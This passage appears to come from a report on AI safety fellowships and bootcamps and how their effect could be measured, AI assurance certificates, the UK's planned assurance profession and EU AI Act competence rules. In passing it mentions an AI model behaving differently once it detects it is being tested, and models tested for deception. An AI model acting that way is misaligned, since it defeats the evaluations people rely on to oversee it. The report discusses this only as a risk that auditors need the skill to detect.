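Suppose a fellowship admits 20 people who already have good degrees, have read about alignment for two years and are applying for safety jobs. A year later, 16 of them have been hired. The placement rate is 80%, but if 14 of those 16 would have been hired without the fellowship, it added only two researchers. A placement rate combines the effects of choosing people well and training them well.

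There is good evidence that much of these programmes' apparent success comes from whom they select. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated would often have found another route into the field. ARENA reports that six of the 26 participants in its summer 2026 course had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety when it ended, and that all six had their offers before it began. Two more had entered a hiring process because they were in London for the course, which is better evidence that the course helped, but neither had the job yet.

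ARENA's main evidence is a survey in which all 26 participants rated themselves out of ten at the start and at the end. The average rose from 3.7 to about 6.4 for interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations. When asked at the end, most participants thought their first ratings had been accurate, but a significant minority said they had underrated themselves, which would make the gains look too large.

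Like the university surveys described earlier, these ratings measure confidence, not skill. By the end, participants were most confident about evaluations, yet some asked for clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. ARENA already sets applicants a coding test, and with little extra work it could test participants' skill by setting a similar one on the last day.

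Bootcamps may help people finish a curriculum more than they help them learn it faster. ARENA's participants guessed that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the same material alone, but one said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". TARA's participants estimated, on average, a 42% chance that they would have finished the curriculum alone. Both figures are guesses by people who had just enjoyed a course, though they fit common experience of studying a hard subject alone.

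In 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey about how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21) together had 75. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond. Even so, the answers suggest that much of what fellows gain is access and reputation, which help them without necessarily making them better researchers.

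AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018 and runs on a small budget, commissioned an outside assessment of its counterfactual effect. The assessment estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became researchers who otherwise would not have, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. That is cheap, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three. The share is far smaller than the placement rates that other programmes advertise, although the camp may choose people who are further from a job. The estimate depends heavily on alumni's own accounts, and the assessors warned that some people who seemed to change course at the camp may not have needed it.

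### Laura Thomas-Walters's audit

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, examined what 17 such programmes, including most of those named here, had published by 2026. She used AI to find the programmes' claims and then checked each figure against the live page.

| What the programmes had published | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
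| Outcome measures chosen before the cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

The boldest figures appear in the least careful documents. LASR Labs' figure of 90% of alumni in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts, and Talos's figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) appears only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot advertised that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the phrase or saying how many graduates it had counted. BlueDot now says on its course page that hundreds of people out of more than 10,000 are working on "making AI go well", which is under 10%. The two figures may cover different courses or years, but readers cannot tell.

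She estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes, so better evidence on whether they work would be worth paying for. She doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, since the programmes are small, young and busy, and their staff rarely have training in evaluation.

She argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer could not have hired someone equally good. If a fellow gets a job at METR that the runner-up would have done just as well, the fellowship has changed who works at METR, but not how much good work METR does. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on whether employers could have hired someone equally good. The closest evidence she found was a report from 80,000 Hours of 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

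### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes using a regression discontinuity design, a method economists have used to study research grants and start-up accelerators. Popular programmes score their applicants and set a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it are probably about equally able, but only those above it get the fellowship. If their careers then differ, the fellowship is the likely reason.

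The study would go like this:

1. Choose the outcome before anyone looks at the data. She suggests full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Take the application scores the programme already holds and mark the cutoff.
3. Ask past applicants for consent, or document a legal basis for using their data, since they supplied it for a different purpose.
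4. Look up what the people near the cutoff are doing now, from LinkedIn and conference proceedings. Whoever does this should not know who got in.
5. Plot the outcome against the score, draw a trend line on each side of the cutoff, and measure the gap between the two lines where they meet it.

Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Of the 40 people who scored 70 to 72, 30 (75%) now work in AI safety. Of the 40 who scored 67 to 69 and were rejected, 22 (55%) do too. The fellowship would advertise a placement rate of about 75%, but its effect near the cutoff would be about 20 percentage points.

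With forty people on each side, a 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to 40 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, the study would need about 85 people on each side, and more once it adds the trend lines. LASR Labs would take years to reach that number. Thomas-Walters therefore wants several programmes to pool their data, which would show whether such fellowships work in general but not which one works best.

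Her method depends on scores being unreliable near the cutoff, and they seem to be. One senior researcher revisited earlier ratings of 60 junior researchers' promise. On a ten-point scale, the average rating had barely changed, but individual ratings had typically shifted by more than a point. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". In three MATS cohorts, all the application data combined explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows.

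A coding test that MATS used predicted which applicants got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Coding ability may still matter, because the fellows who got in had mostly done well on the test, and their scores may have differed too little to predict their ratings. Mentors' ratings are also imprecise, because a mentor who likes a fellow tends to score them highly on everything.

### Where the comparison would fall short

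MATS would be an awkward place to start because it has no single cutoff. Its clearest cutoff separates the top 600 or so applicants, who go forward to mentors, from the rest. But MATS found that mentors almost never pick the people just above it, so comparing the two sides would mean comparing one group of rejected applicants with another. The cutoff that matters is in each mentor's own ranking, between the last person to get an offer and the first to miss out. The 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026 would be a natural comparison group, as long as the study records which of them got a place later.

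Some rejected applicants also apply again or join a different fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants, had applied before. If people who narrowly miss MATS join LASR Labs and end up in the same kinds of jobs as MATS fellows, comparing the two groups would suggest that MATS made no difference. That might be correct about MATS, but it wouldn't show that fellowships in general make no difference. A pooled study should record every other programme that each person attended, and ideally compare people who did one fellowship with people who did none.

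The method also measures the effect only on borderline applicants. This makes it much more useful to a funder deciding whether a programme should grow from 60 places to 70 than to one deciding whether it should exist at all. It doesn't measure the quality of fellows' research or show whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally capable. Finding that out requires asking employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was on the final list and what they would have done without this candidate.

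### What the programmes replied

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, answered that its main purpose is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there eventually. In the alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters replied that a focus on speed makes the comparison easier, since the time to a first safety job is simple to measure for both groups.

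Kidd objected more strongly to another commenter's suggestion to choose one round of fellows by lottery from the best applicants. Mentors are volunteers, and the best will not work with someone they did not choose. Good mentors are scarcer than good fellows, so Kidd thinks wasting mentors' time could do lasting harm, particularly if very capable AI is only a few years away. The most valuable results, such as new organisations and important research, take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long time to wait.

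These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to Thomas-Walters's own proposal. It uses past decisions, so no mentor has to take anyone. The delay also matters little, because MATS has run since late 2021 and most of its early fellows passed the 18-month mark long ago. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, which funds many of these programmes, has done detailed internal investigations of MATS that it never published. Coefficient Giving may therefore know more about the effect than is public, and publishing even a summary would help other funders and applicants.

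A member of ML4Good's staff made a different objection that is harder to answer, which is that a study of borderline applicants leaves out the people a bootcamp mainly exists for. The 15th-best applicant is much like the 16th, but the best three may have more impact than the other 12 together. The cutoff also isn't always arbitrary, since a programme with room for 25 may find only 15 people good enough.

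Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so their counterfactual gain could be small. That seems right about getting a job, but it may be wrong about founding an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, says that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. If he is right, that one case could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, and an average would not show it. He has since become a MATS mentor, so he isn't neutral. The best way to check each such claim is probably to ask co-founders and funders what they were planning before the fellowship.

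Another commenter argued that selection is itself a service. If a programme picks 120 people from 2,200 and watches them work for three months, an employer doesn't have to. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they learn more from working with someone directly, or from a strong recommendation by a person they trust, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Thomas-Walters accepted the point and suggested measuring the value of selection by asking employers what finding the same person would have cost them. But a programme that mainly sorts people could do it faster. Some of those interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but leave less time for research.

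The debate prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment gives the survey's response rate, an estimate for people who didn't reply, the full cost per outcome and the method's limitations. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before running the bootcamps. The assessment has no comparison group yet, but ML4Good plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. If it publishes that comparison, it would be the first of these programmes to do so.

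### Thousands of fellows, few people to supervise them

Even a fellowship that trains people well can add little if nobody has room to employ them. MATS's interviewees said the field has many promising juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior person can guide only a few others before quality suffers, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. Żurek reaches a similar conclusion in a review of published evidence on hiring, and also finds shortages of research managers, information security experts and experienced operations staff.

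Better AI tools may make this worse. The interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written bad code, while junior ones often accept it. They also said that organisations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors to run experiments. The interviewees thought three months is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well under close supervision. MATS's extensions, which last up to a year, partly address this.

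Żurek still thinks new programmes could do a lot of good if they recruit more senior people or train people for hard-to-fill jobs. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and one who supports five junior colleagues may add more than a sixth junior would. Yet most fellowships select for research ability, and few exist for security or operations. MATS has started to offer tracks in systems security and in founding and building organisations.

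The mentor shortage is a reason for a funder with money for one more programme to support research managers and security engineers rather than another fellowship for junior researchers. Someone choosing a route can start with a free 30-hour course to find out whether the subject appeals. A bootcamp suits someone who can program but has never trained a model, and a mentored fellowship suits someone who is ready to do research and needs a supervisor and a reference. Someone who can already get a safety job should usually take it. Kidd gives similar advice, since MATS pays less than such a job and carries less prestige.

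## What do existing AI certificates prove, and what is the UK government building?

Employers of AI safety researchers mostly trust work they have seen someone do, which is why they give so much weight to fellowships and work tests. A hospital that wants an outside auditor to check an AI system can rarely judge the auditor this way, so it needs someone else to vouch for them. Several private organisations sell certificates that they say do this. The British government found the quality of these certificates hard to judge, and is trying to create a recognised profession with its own standards.

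### What the AIGP exam tests

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. Candidates answer 100 questions at a test centre or at home. They have two and a half hours, or 90 seconds per question, plus a 15-minute break.

Training Camp, a company that prepares people for the exam, lists no prerequisites but recommends a background in privacy, compliance, risk or AI. The questions are multiple choice, and about 30% are based on a scenario. Candidates need 300 points to pass, on a scale from 100 to 500. The exam costs $799 for people who aren't IAPP members. The syllabus covers the European Union's AI Act, an American government framework for managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

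IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025) describes the syllabus as what an AI governance professional should know and be able to do. A multiple-choice exam tests knowledge much better than ability. For example, a question might describe a bank that wants an AI system to score loan applicants, and the candidate would have to recognise which of the listed rules apply. An auditor at a real bank would get hundreds of pages of documents and have to notice that nobody had tested the system on applicants under 25. Passing the exam is therefore decent evidence that a governance specialist knows the rules, but weak evidence that an auditor can find a fault.

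IAPP gives each candidate a pass or fail result, an overall score and a percentage for each part of the syllabus. An employer who cares mainly about one subject could ask an applicant for these percentages.

The certification lasts two years, and holders need 20 credits of continuing education in that time, according to Training Camp. IAPP revised the syllabus in February 2025 and again in February 2026. Someone who passed in January 2026 is therefore certified until January 2028 on a syllabus that IAPP replaced within weeks. Continuing education should cover the changes, but attending a course is weaker evidence of knowledge than passing another exam.

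IAPP also sells preparation classes and a practice exam, which could be a conflict of interest. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* says its instructors cannot see the real exams, because accreditation rules require the association to keep teaching and certification separate. Because of this separation, and because candidates don't have to take a course, the AIGP is a certification in the American sense described earlier rather than a certificate of completion.

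### Certificates for auditors

Other schemes are aimed at auditors. Groves and colleagues name BABL AI and ForHumanity, which train and certify AI auditors, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which offers training and a code of conduct. Before relying on such a certificate, a buyer should ask whether the people who teach the course also decide who passes, since an organisation that earns money from training has a reason not to fail its customers.

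Another group of certificates covers ISO/IEC 42001. A speaker at a panel reported by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, said that organisations were widely adopting the standard and that people could now be certified to audit against it. Such a certificate can only be as informative as the standard, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Someone may learn to check that a company wrote an impact assessment without ever having to judge its quality.

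A newer standard sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including for their skills and independence. ICAEW lists the skills as technical AI, auditing, ethics, law and regulation, and knowledge of the client's industry. Putting the requirement on the firm seems sensible, because few individuals would have all these skills.

The UK government concluded in its September 2025 roadmap that some existing certifications can show competence in AI assurance, but that their quality is hard to establish. It also found that none came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), Britain's official accreditation body. This means that UKAS had not checked whether the issuers assess people competently and fairly, not that the certificates are bad. The finding would also cover issuers accredited only abroad.

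### Why the government chose to start with people

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance.

| Route | What someone would check | Main attraction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | An individual's skills | Firms can show that their staff are qualified, and newcomers can see a career | The necessary courses and qualifications are incomplete, and the profession has no clear boundary |
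| Certify processes | A method, such as a bias audit | Customers know what they are buying | Certification is slow and expensive, and most services are made to order |
| Accredit firms | Whether a firm is competent and impartial | An official mark that customers can look up | Firms differ too much, and there are few standards to assess them against |

The evidence on cost and delay comes from cybersecurity. In a 2021 survey of product certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the price. A year is a long time for an AI testing method, and certification would make it harder for a firm to change its process as practice improved. The government also worried that certifying a method would suggest that experts agree on it when they do not.

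The government thought the most feasible step for firms was to certify that their general management arrangements let them deliver a consistent service. A firm could get this certificate without employing anyone who can test a language model.

It concluded that certifying people had the most potential in the near term. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the Alliance for Data Science Professionals already certified data scientists. The government used the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for the cyber security profession, as its example.

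A good reason to certify people before firms or processes is that a code of ethics and a list of skills can be written before technical standards are settled. The ability to design a fair test also goes out of date more slowly than any particular test. The government's own argument is weaker, because it rejected the other two routes partly for lack of settled standards in AI assurance, yet admits that nobody knows exactly which combination of skills assurance professionals need.

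The same lack of agreement explains why the government wrote that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". It wanted a voluntary code and a skills framework first, then a certification or registration scheme, probably beginning with AI auditing because that is relatively mature. Even auditing is not very mature, though. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems as a whole, found that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role, which would make it hard to license auditors. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. In American aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in a specific quality management standard.

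### How short of skills is the industry?

The UK government estimates that AI assurance employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Assurance firms, particularly small ones, told the government that they struggled to attract and keep people with the right skills, and that the lack of qualifications made candidates harder to find. This evidence comes from employers' accounts rather than vacancy or wage data, so it shows that firms have trouble hiring but not how many people they need.

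Groves and colleagues cite evidence that demand for independent AI assurance has lagged behind supply. Both findings could be true if the industry has enough people overall but too few who combine technical, legal and sector knowledge. In that case, training thousands of new generalists would not help much.

Forecasts don't settle the number either. If Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI, the government expects the market to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years and reach £18.8 billion by 2035, almost 19 times its present size. When the government launched its consortium on AI assurance in June 2026, BCS published that forecast alongside a statement from techUK, a trade association, that the market could grow six-fold over the next decade. Training enough people would require very different plans under the two forecasts.

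### What an AI auditor has to be able to do

The UK government did research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to identify the auditor competencies described earlier. The table shows how they would apply to an invented audit of a hospital chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

| Competency | Who needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and how to reduce them | All auditors | Knows that the chatbot may make up a dose, and which safeguards help |
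| Regulation and ethics | All auditors | Finds out whether the law treats the chatbot as a medical device |
| The sector | All auditors | Recognises which wrong answers could harm a patient |
| Effects on society | All auditors | Asks whether the chatbot works for patients who write poor English |
| Deeper technical knowledge | Technical auditors | Designs and runs the tests |
| Leadership and strategy | Governance auditors | Persuades the board to give someone the power to switch the chatbot off |

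The researchers also found that Britain's occupational standards, which describe what particular jobs require, already include these skills but do not mention AI assurance or explain how to combine them. Firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. The AIGP and courses in cybersecurity, data science, internal audit and software engineering may each teach part of the job, but the researchers found no clear route into the work for newcomers. An experienced internal auditor can therefore add AI to an existing career, while a graduate has to find a firm willing to train them.

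Other lists of competencies are longer. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), on audits of whether a system copes with unusual or hostile conditions, lists machine learning, software engineering, cybersecurity, statistics, law or policy, auditing and knowledge of the field. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) includes business processes and corporate governance. For audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) requires at least deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and expects audit organisations to subcontract whatever they lack.

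No one could be expert in all of this, so a certificate for an individual can cover only part of an audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* suggests that a team lacking some expertise should state in its report how that limits the conclusions. A team without a pharmacist could still audit the hospital's chatbot, but it would have to report that it had not checked whether the answers were medically accurate, and the hospital would learn more from that than from a list of the team's certificates.

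### How SFIA describes the same work

The Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA) is an international framework for describing jobs in computing. It separates professional skills, meaning what someone is responsible for doing, from seven levels of responsibility, which run from following instructions to setting an organisation's strategy. It also lists the knowledge people need to work with colleagues in other roles.

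SFIA divides AI assurance among four roles:

- Engineers build and run AI systems with safeguards in them.
- Governance specialists set the rules and judge the risks.
- Change specialists help staff adapt to the systems.
- Independent auditors check whether the rules and safeguards work.

Auditors must not design or run the systems or rules they audit, because they would then be checking their own work. *Can AI be Auditable?* similarly calls it a serious conflict of interest for a firm to act as both consultant and auditor for a client.

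SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for AI Assurance / AI Governance Role Archetypes* describes the independent auditor at three levels. The right-hand column applies each level to the shop's refund agent from earlier sections.

| Level | What the auditor does | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Carries out planned audit work under direction, reviews evidence and reports weaknesses | Checks the agent's payment records against the £50 limit |
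| 5 | Plans and leads audits, and judges whether the safeguards are adequate | Decides which safeguards to examine, and concludes whether the shop would notice a fault |
| 6 | Sets the organisation's approach to audit and challenges senior managers | Decides that every agent that handles money needs a yearly audit, and tells the board which have not had one |

The three levels help an employer more than the job title does, because an "AI auditor" could work at any of them. A certificate could also state the level at which the holder has shown they can work.

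In SFIA's description, engineers start at level 1 but auditors start at level 4, where people already work independently and supervise others. The description is only illustrative, and an organisation could create a junior auditor post. Still, it fits the Turing researchers' finding that newcomers have no obvious way in, and suggests that most auditors will have to start in engineering or ordinary audit.

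Under SFIA, auditors should trace data and models from design to operation, understand how AI systems realistically fail, and question evidence. SFIA covers independence in more detail than the Turing research does, but its description of the auditor does not mention knowledge of the sector or of effects on society. A good competency framework would need all three. It would also need a test, such as an exam or a work sample, because SFIA describes what people do at each level but has no way to show that they can do it.

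### What practitioners doubt about certification

Groves and colleagues published the most detailed account of what people in the industry think about this. They interviewed 15 people, including auditors, AI model evaluators, members of standards bodies and people who run training or certification. They asked what AI assurance is for, what an independent profession could contribute and what it would need to work well.

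Nearly all interviewees thought that some form of certification or accreditation would help, and most wanted governments or national accreditation schemes to support it. They agreed less about who should run it, and many suggested their own organisation. The researchers acknowledge that the interviewees have a stake in the outcome, so the interviewees' support for certification is weaker evidence than their doubts about it.

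One doubt was that buyers can't tell a good certificate from a bad one. An interviewee with a stake in certification said that some certifications "just look nice" while others imply real capability. Another certificate would not solve this unless someone buyers already trust had checked it, which is the argument for involving UKAS.

Another concern was that the best people may not bother to get certified. Experienced practitioners already have a reputation, so the first people to get certified could be those without one, and a certificate might then suggest inexperience. One interviewee proposed separate levels for newcomers and people already in the field. Registration, in the British sense of assessing the skills someone already has, would probably attract experienced auditors more than a course would.

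Interviewees also worried that certificates would go out of date. One, who works on model evaluation, estimated that the methods for testing AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. Groves and colleagues note that toxicologists recertify every five years. That interval would be far too long for someone who tests AI agents, though probably acceptable for the underlying statistics and audit skills. BCS argues that professional bodies address this through continuing education, but such education can require very little, as the AIGP's renewal rule shows.

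An auditor's most dangerous mistake would be to assume that a general certificate covers a specialised field, and to approve a system for a bank or a hospital without understanding how it could do harm there. Groves and colleagues point to privacy, where professionals can start with a general certification and add one for healthcare. But they also report that assurance works best when a team does it. Certifying individuals, even in separate tracks, would not show that a lawyer and an engineer can explain their findings to each other, which interviewees considered a skill in itself.

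Two interviewees wanted regulators to act against people who break professional norms. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, proposing an independent body that would certify auditors, review the quality of their audits and withdraw their credentials if necessary. It also suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, since a similar rule has improved results in financial auditing. These measures give a certificate much of its value, because buyers can rely more on a credential that its holder could lose for bad work.

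Industry and government have largely accepted these doubts. In September 2025, techUK (2025) reported from a workshop that certifying professionals would support their legitimacy and might raise standards but "is not a silver bullet", a phrase Groves and colleagues had used two months earlier. The government's decision to start with voluntary measures also avoids some of the problems, at least for now. But it doesn't address the concern of interviewees who thought the profession would struggle to develop unless the law required audits.

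### The consortium's first year

In June 2026, nine months after publishing the roadmap, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to carry out its plan. BCS leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan chairs it. The other members of the core group are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. The consortium will run for an initial year.

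The consortium's three main tasks in the roadmap were a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurance providers need. BCS now lists five areas of work.

| Area | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills | A skills and competencies framework that takes account of cybersecurity, data science and internal audit |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration |
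| Access to information | A statement of what assurance providers need to see |
| Data standards | Recommendations on data standards, and on making British requirements compatible with those of other countries |
| The profession | Recommendations on how to expand it and whether to certify or register its members |

The government had intended to develop a certification or registration scheme once the code and the skills framework were in place, but the consortium now has to produce all three within a year. BCS considers a professional register the likely way for people to show that they follow the code. The register could open before the skills framework is good enough to assess anyone, and it would then only list people who had promised to follow the code.

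In its policy recommendations, BCS wants the government to require AI practitioners to be professionally registered, ideally with chartered status. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, made a similar case at a conference in September. BCS may be right, and it has relevant experience, but it would probably benefit from a register. The consortium should therefore consider other bodies that could keep the register, and should publish its reasons for choosing one.

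The map of information could matter as much as the skills framework. A highly skilled auditor who gets only the developer's documents can check what the company wrote about its tests but cannot repeat them. The UK government lists five kinds of information that auditors may need:

- the limits on what the system should do;
- its inputs and outputs, including training data;
- the algorithm and its parameters;
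- the arrangements for monitoring and changing the system;
- the documents that describe how the company manages it.

Companies hesitate to share these because they want to protect trade secrets and security. Guidelines that set out the access each type of audit needs would also show which skills the auditor can use.

The consortium has made progress but does not seem to have published a finished code or framework. techUK's *One year on* (2026) set the agenda for a review meeting in London on 28 September, where practitioners were to compare the "emerging" skills framework with their own experience. techUK wrote then that the industry still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards. When it announced its paper *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, it described the consortium as "driving work on the profession". The consortium's one-year term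 runs until about June 2027, so it is not late.

Regulators need some of the same skills because they have to judge the audits companies send them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which several British regulators work together, has relaunched a group for sharing AI audit skills and invited other regulators to join. This modest step doesn't depend on the new profession.

The consortium's membership may limit how useful the framework is for AI safety. The core group is strong on accreditation, measurement, standards and quality management, but it includes no developer of advanced AI models and no organisation that mainly tests them. The consortium also has observers and an industry advisory group, led by techUK, who could supply some knowledge of how these models are built and tested. Without that knowledge, the framework will probably describe someone who can audit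 a bank's lending system well but would not notice a model behaving differently because it had detected that it was being tested.

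## What do laws and bills require of the people who build, oversee and check AI?

Britain's planned register of AI assurance professionals will be voluntary. European Union law requires that competent people oversee high-risk AI systems, but this duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The United States has no federal law on who may check an AI system, although several bills would create one.

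The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on "providers", which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on "deployers", which use them at work. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems. Some of these are products or safety parts of products, such as medical devices. Others are used for purposes the Act lists, including deciding who gets a loan or a job. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the digital omnibus, changed many of the details.

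| Who must be competent | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who work with AI | AI Act, Article 4 | In force since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| People who oversee a high-risk system | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
| Notified bodies, which check some high-risk systems | AI Act, Article 31 | In force since August 2025 |
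| Firms that certify companies' AI management | ISO/IEC 42006 | Published in 2025, voluntary |
| Outside checkers of the largest American developers | FRONTIER Act and rival drafts | Not law |

None of these rules sets a qualification for the engineers who build AI. The AI Act regulates what a provider makes, so the provider must test and document a high-risk system, and it is up to the provider to hire people who can. Article 4 contains the only duty in the table that covers the engineers.

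### Staff who work with AI

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures that support the development of that literacy. The measures must take account of the staff's knowledge, experience and training, the setting in which they use the system, and the people it will affect. Under the new text, organisations need not guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual.

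Article 4 no longer requires a particular result, only effort. A bank that gives its loan officers a sensible course now complies, even if some of them learn nothing from it.

The EU said it made the change mainly because stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and because the duty added to the compliance burden, particularly for small firms. The first reason is fair, because Article 4 covers all AI systems, so a hairdresser with a booking chatbot had the same duty as a hospital. But the EU could have kept the stricter wording for high-risk systems and relaxed it for the rest. The change probably weakens the law less than it seems to, since the Act never defined "sufficient" and inspectors would have struggled to enforce the duty.

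The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, must recommend common objectives. If those objectives describe abilities, such as recognising when a system's answer needs a second check, employers will at least know what to train people to do.

The Act's main list of fines leaves out Article 4, so each country decides what to do about a breach. But the omnibus made the Commission's AI Office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those that form part of very large online platforms. The Office can fine the providers of these systems for breaking any applicable provision, even one missing from the main list. So the Office could apparently fine OpenAI over staff training, while a bank could be fined only if its own country's law allows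 it.

### People who oversee a high-risk system

Under Article 26, a deployer must give the job of overseeing a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Article 14 makes this more concrete. It requires the provider to design the system so that the overseer can do five things, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
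- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override it;
- stop the system.

This is close to a job description for the loan officer from earlier sections. The word "authority" matters because even a well-trained officer will rarely overrule the system if they have to get through 200 applications a day and justify every refusal to follow it. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

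The omnibus postponed both articles without changing their wording. They would have applied to the listed uses from August 2026 and to products from August 2027, but were delayed by 16 and 12 months respectively. The EU says it postponed them because the technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the bodies that check systems.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never has it redesigned may therefore never have to give its loan officers the training in Article 26. Until the rules apply to its system, the bank has only the weaker duty in Article 4. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

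### Notified bodies

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority designates to check products before they go on sale. Notified bodies already check medical devices and lifts. Article 31 of the AI Act requires those that check AI to be independent of the provider, and their staff may not have helped to design the system or sold advice about it. They must always have enough people with experience of the relevant kinds of AI, of data, and of the Act's technical requirements. They must also know enough to judge the work of any subcontractor. The article sets no exam, degree or minimum years of experience, so the national authority has to judge whether the staff are competent.

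For most of the uses listed as high-risk, including lending and hiring, the provider assesses its own system. Outside assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems and to products whose own safety laws already require it. The law therefore does not require anyone outside the provider to be competent to check the bank's system before launch.

The omnibus made it easier to become a notified body for AI. An organisation can make a single application under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law allows it. Bodies already designated for certain products may also assess the AI in them straight away, provided that an authority has checked their independence and competence against the main parts of Article 31. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. This should reduce the shortage of assessors, but it is only safe if the authority checked their competence in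 AI specifically. A body that knows heart monitors thoroughly might have nobody who would notice that a model's test data had leaked into its training data.

A more helpful change is that a designation must now use a standard list of codes to show which types of AI system the notified body may assess. This makes it harder to mistake a general designation for a specialised one. The AI Office can also immediately withdraw work it has delegated to a notified body if the body does it badly.

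### ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42006 is the newer standard for firms that certify companies' AI management against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds requirements about AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems.

The general standard requires the firm to set its own criteria for what each auditor and reviewer has to know in each technical area, assess its people against them, keep records, and observe its auditors at work from time to time. An accreditation body such as UKAS then checks whether the firm does all this. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies which AI subjects the firm's criteria have to cover.

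The firm can update its criteria as soon as practice changes, without waiting for an international committee, but two accredited firms may expect quite different things of their auditors. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace any assessment that the AI Act requires.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license checkers

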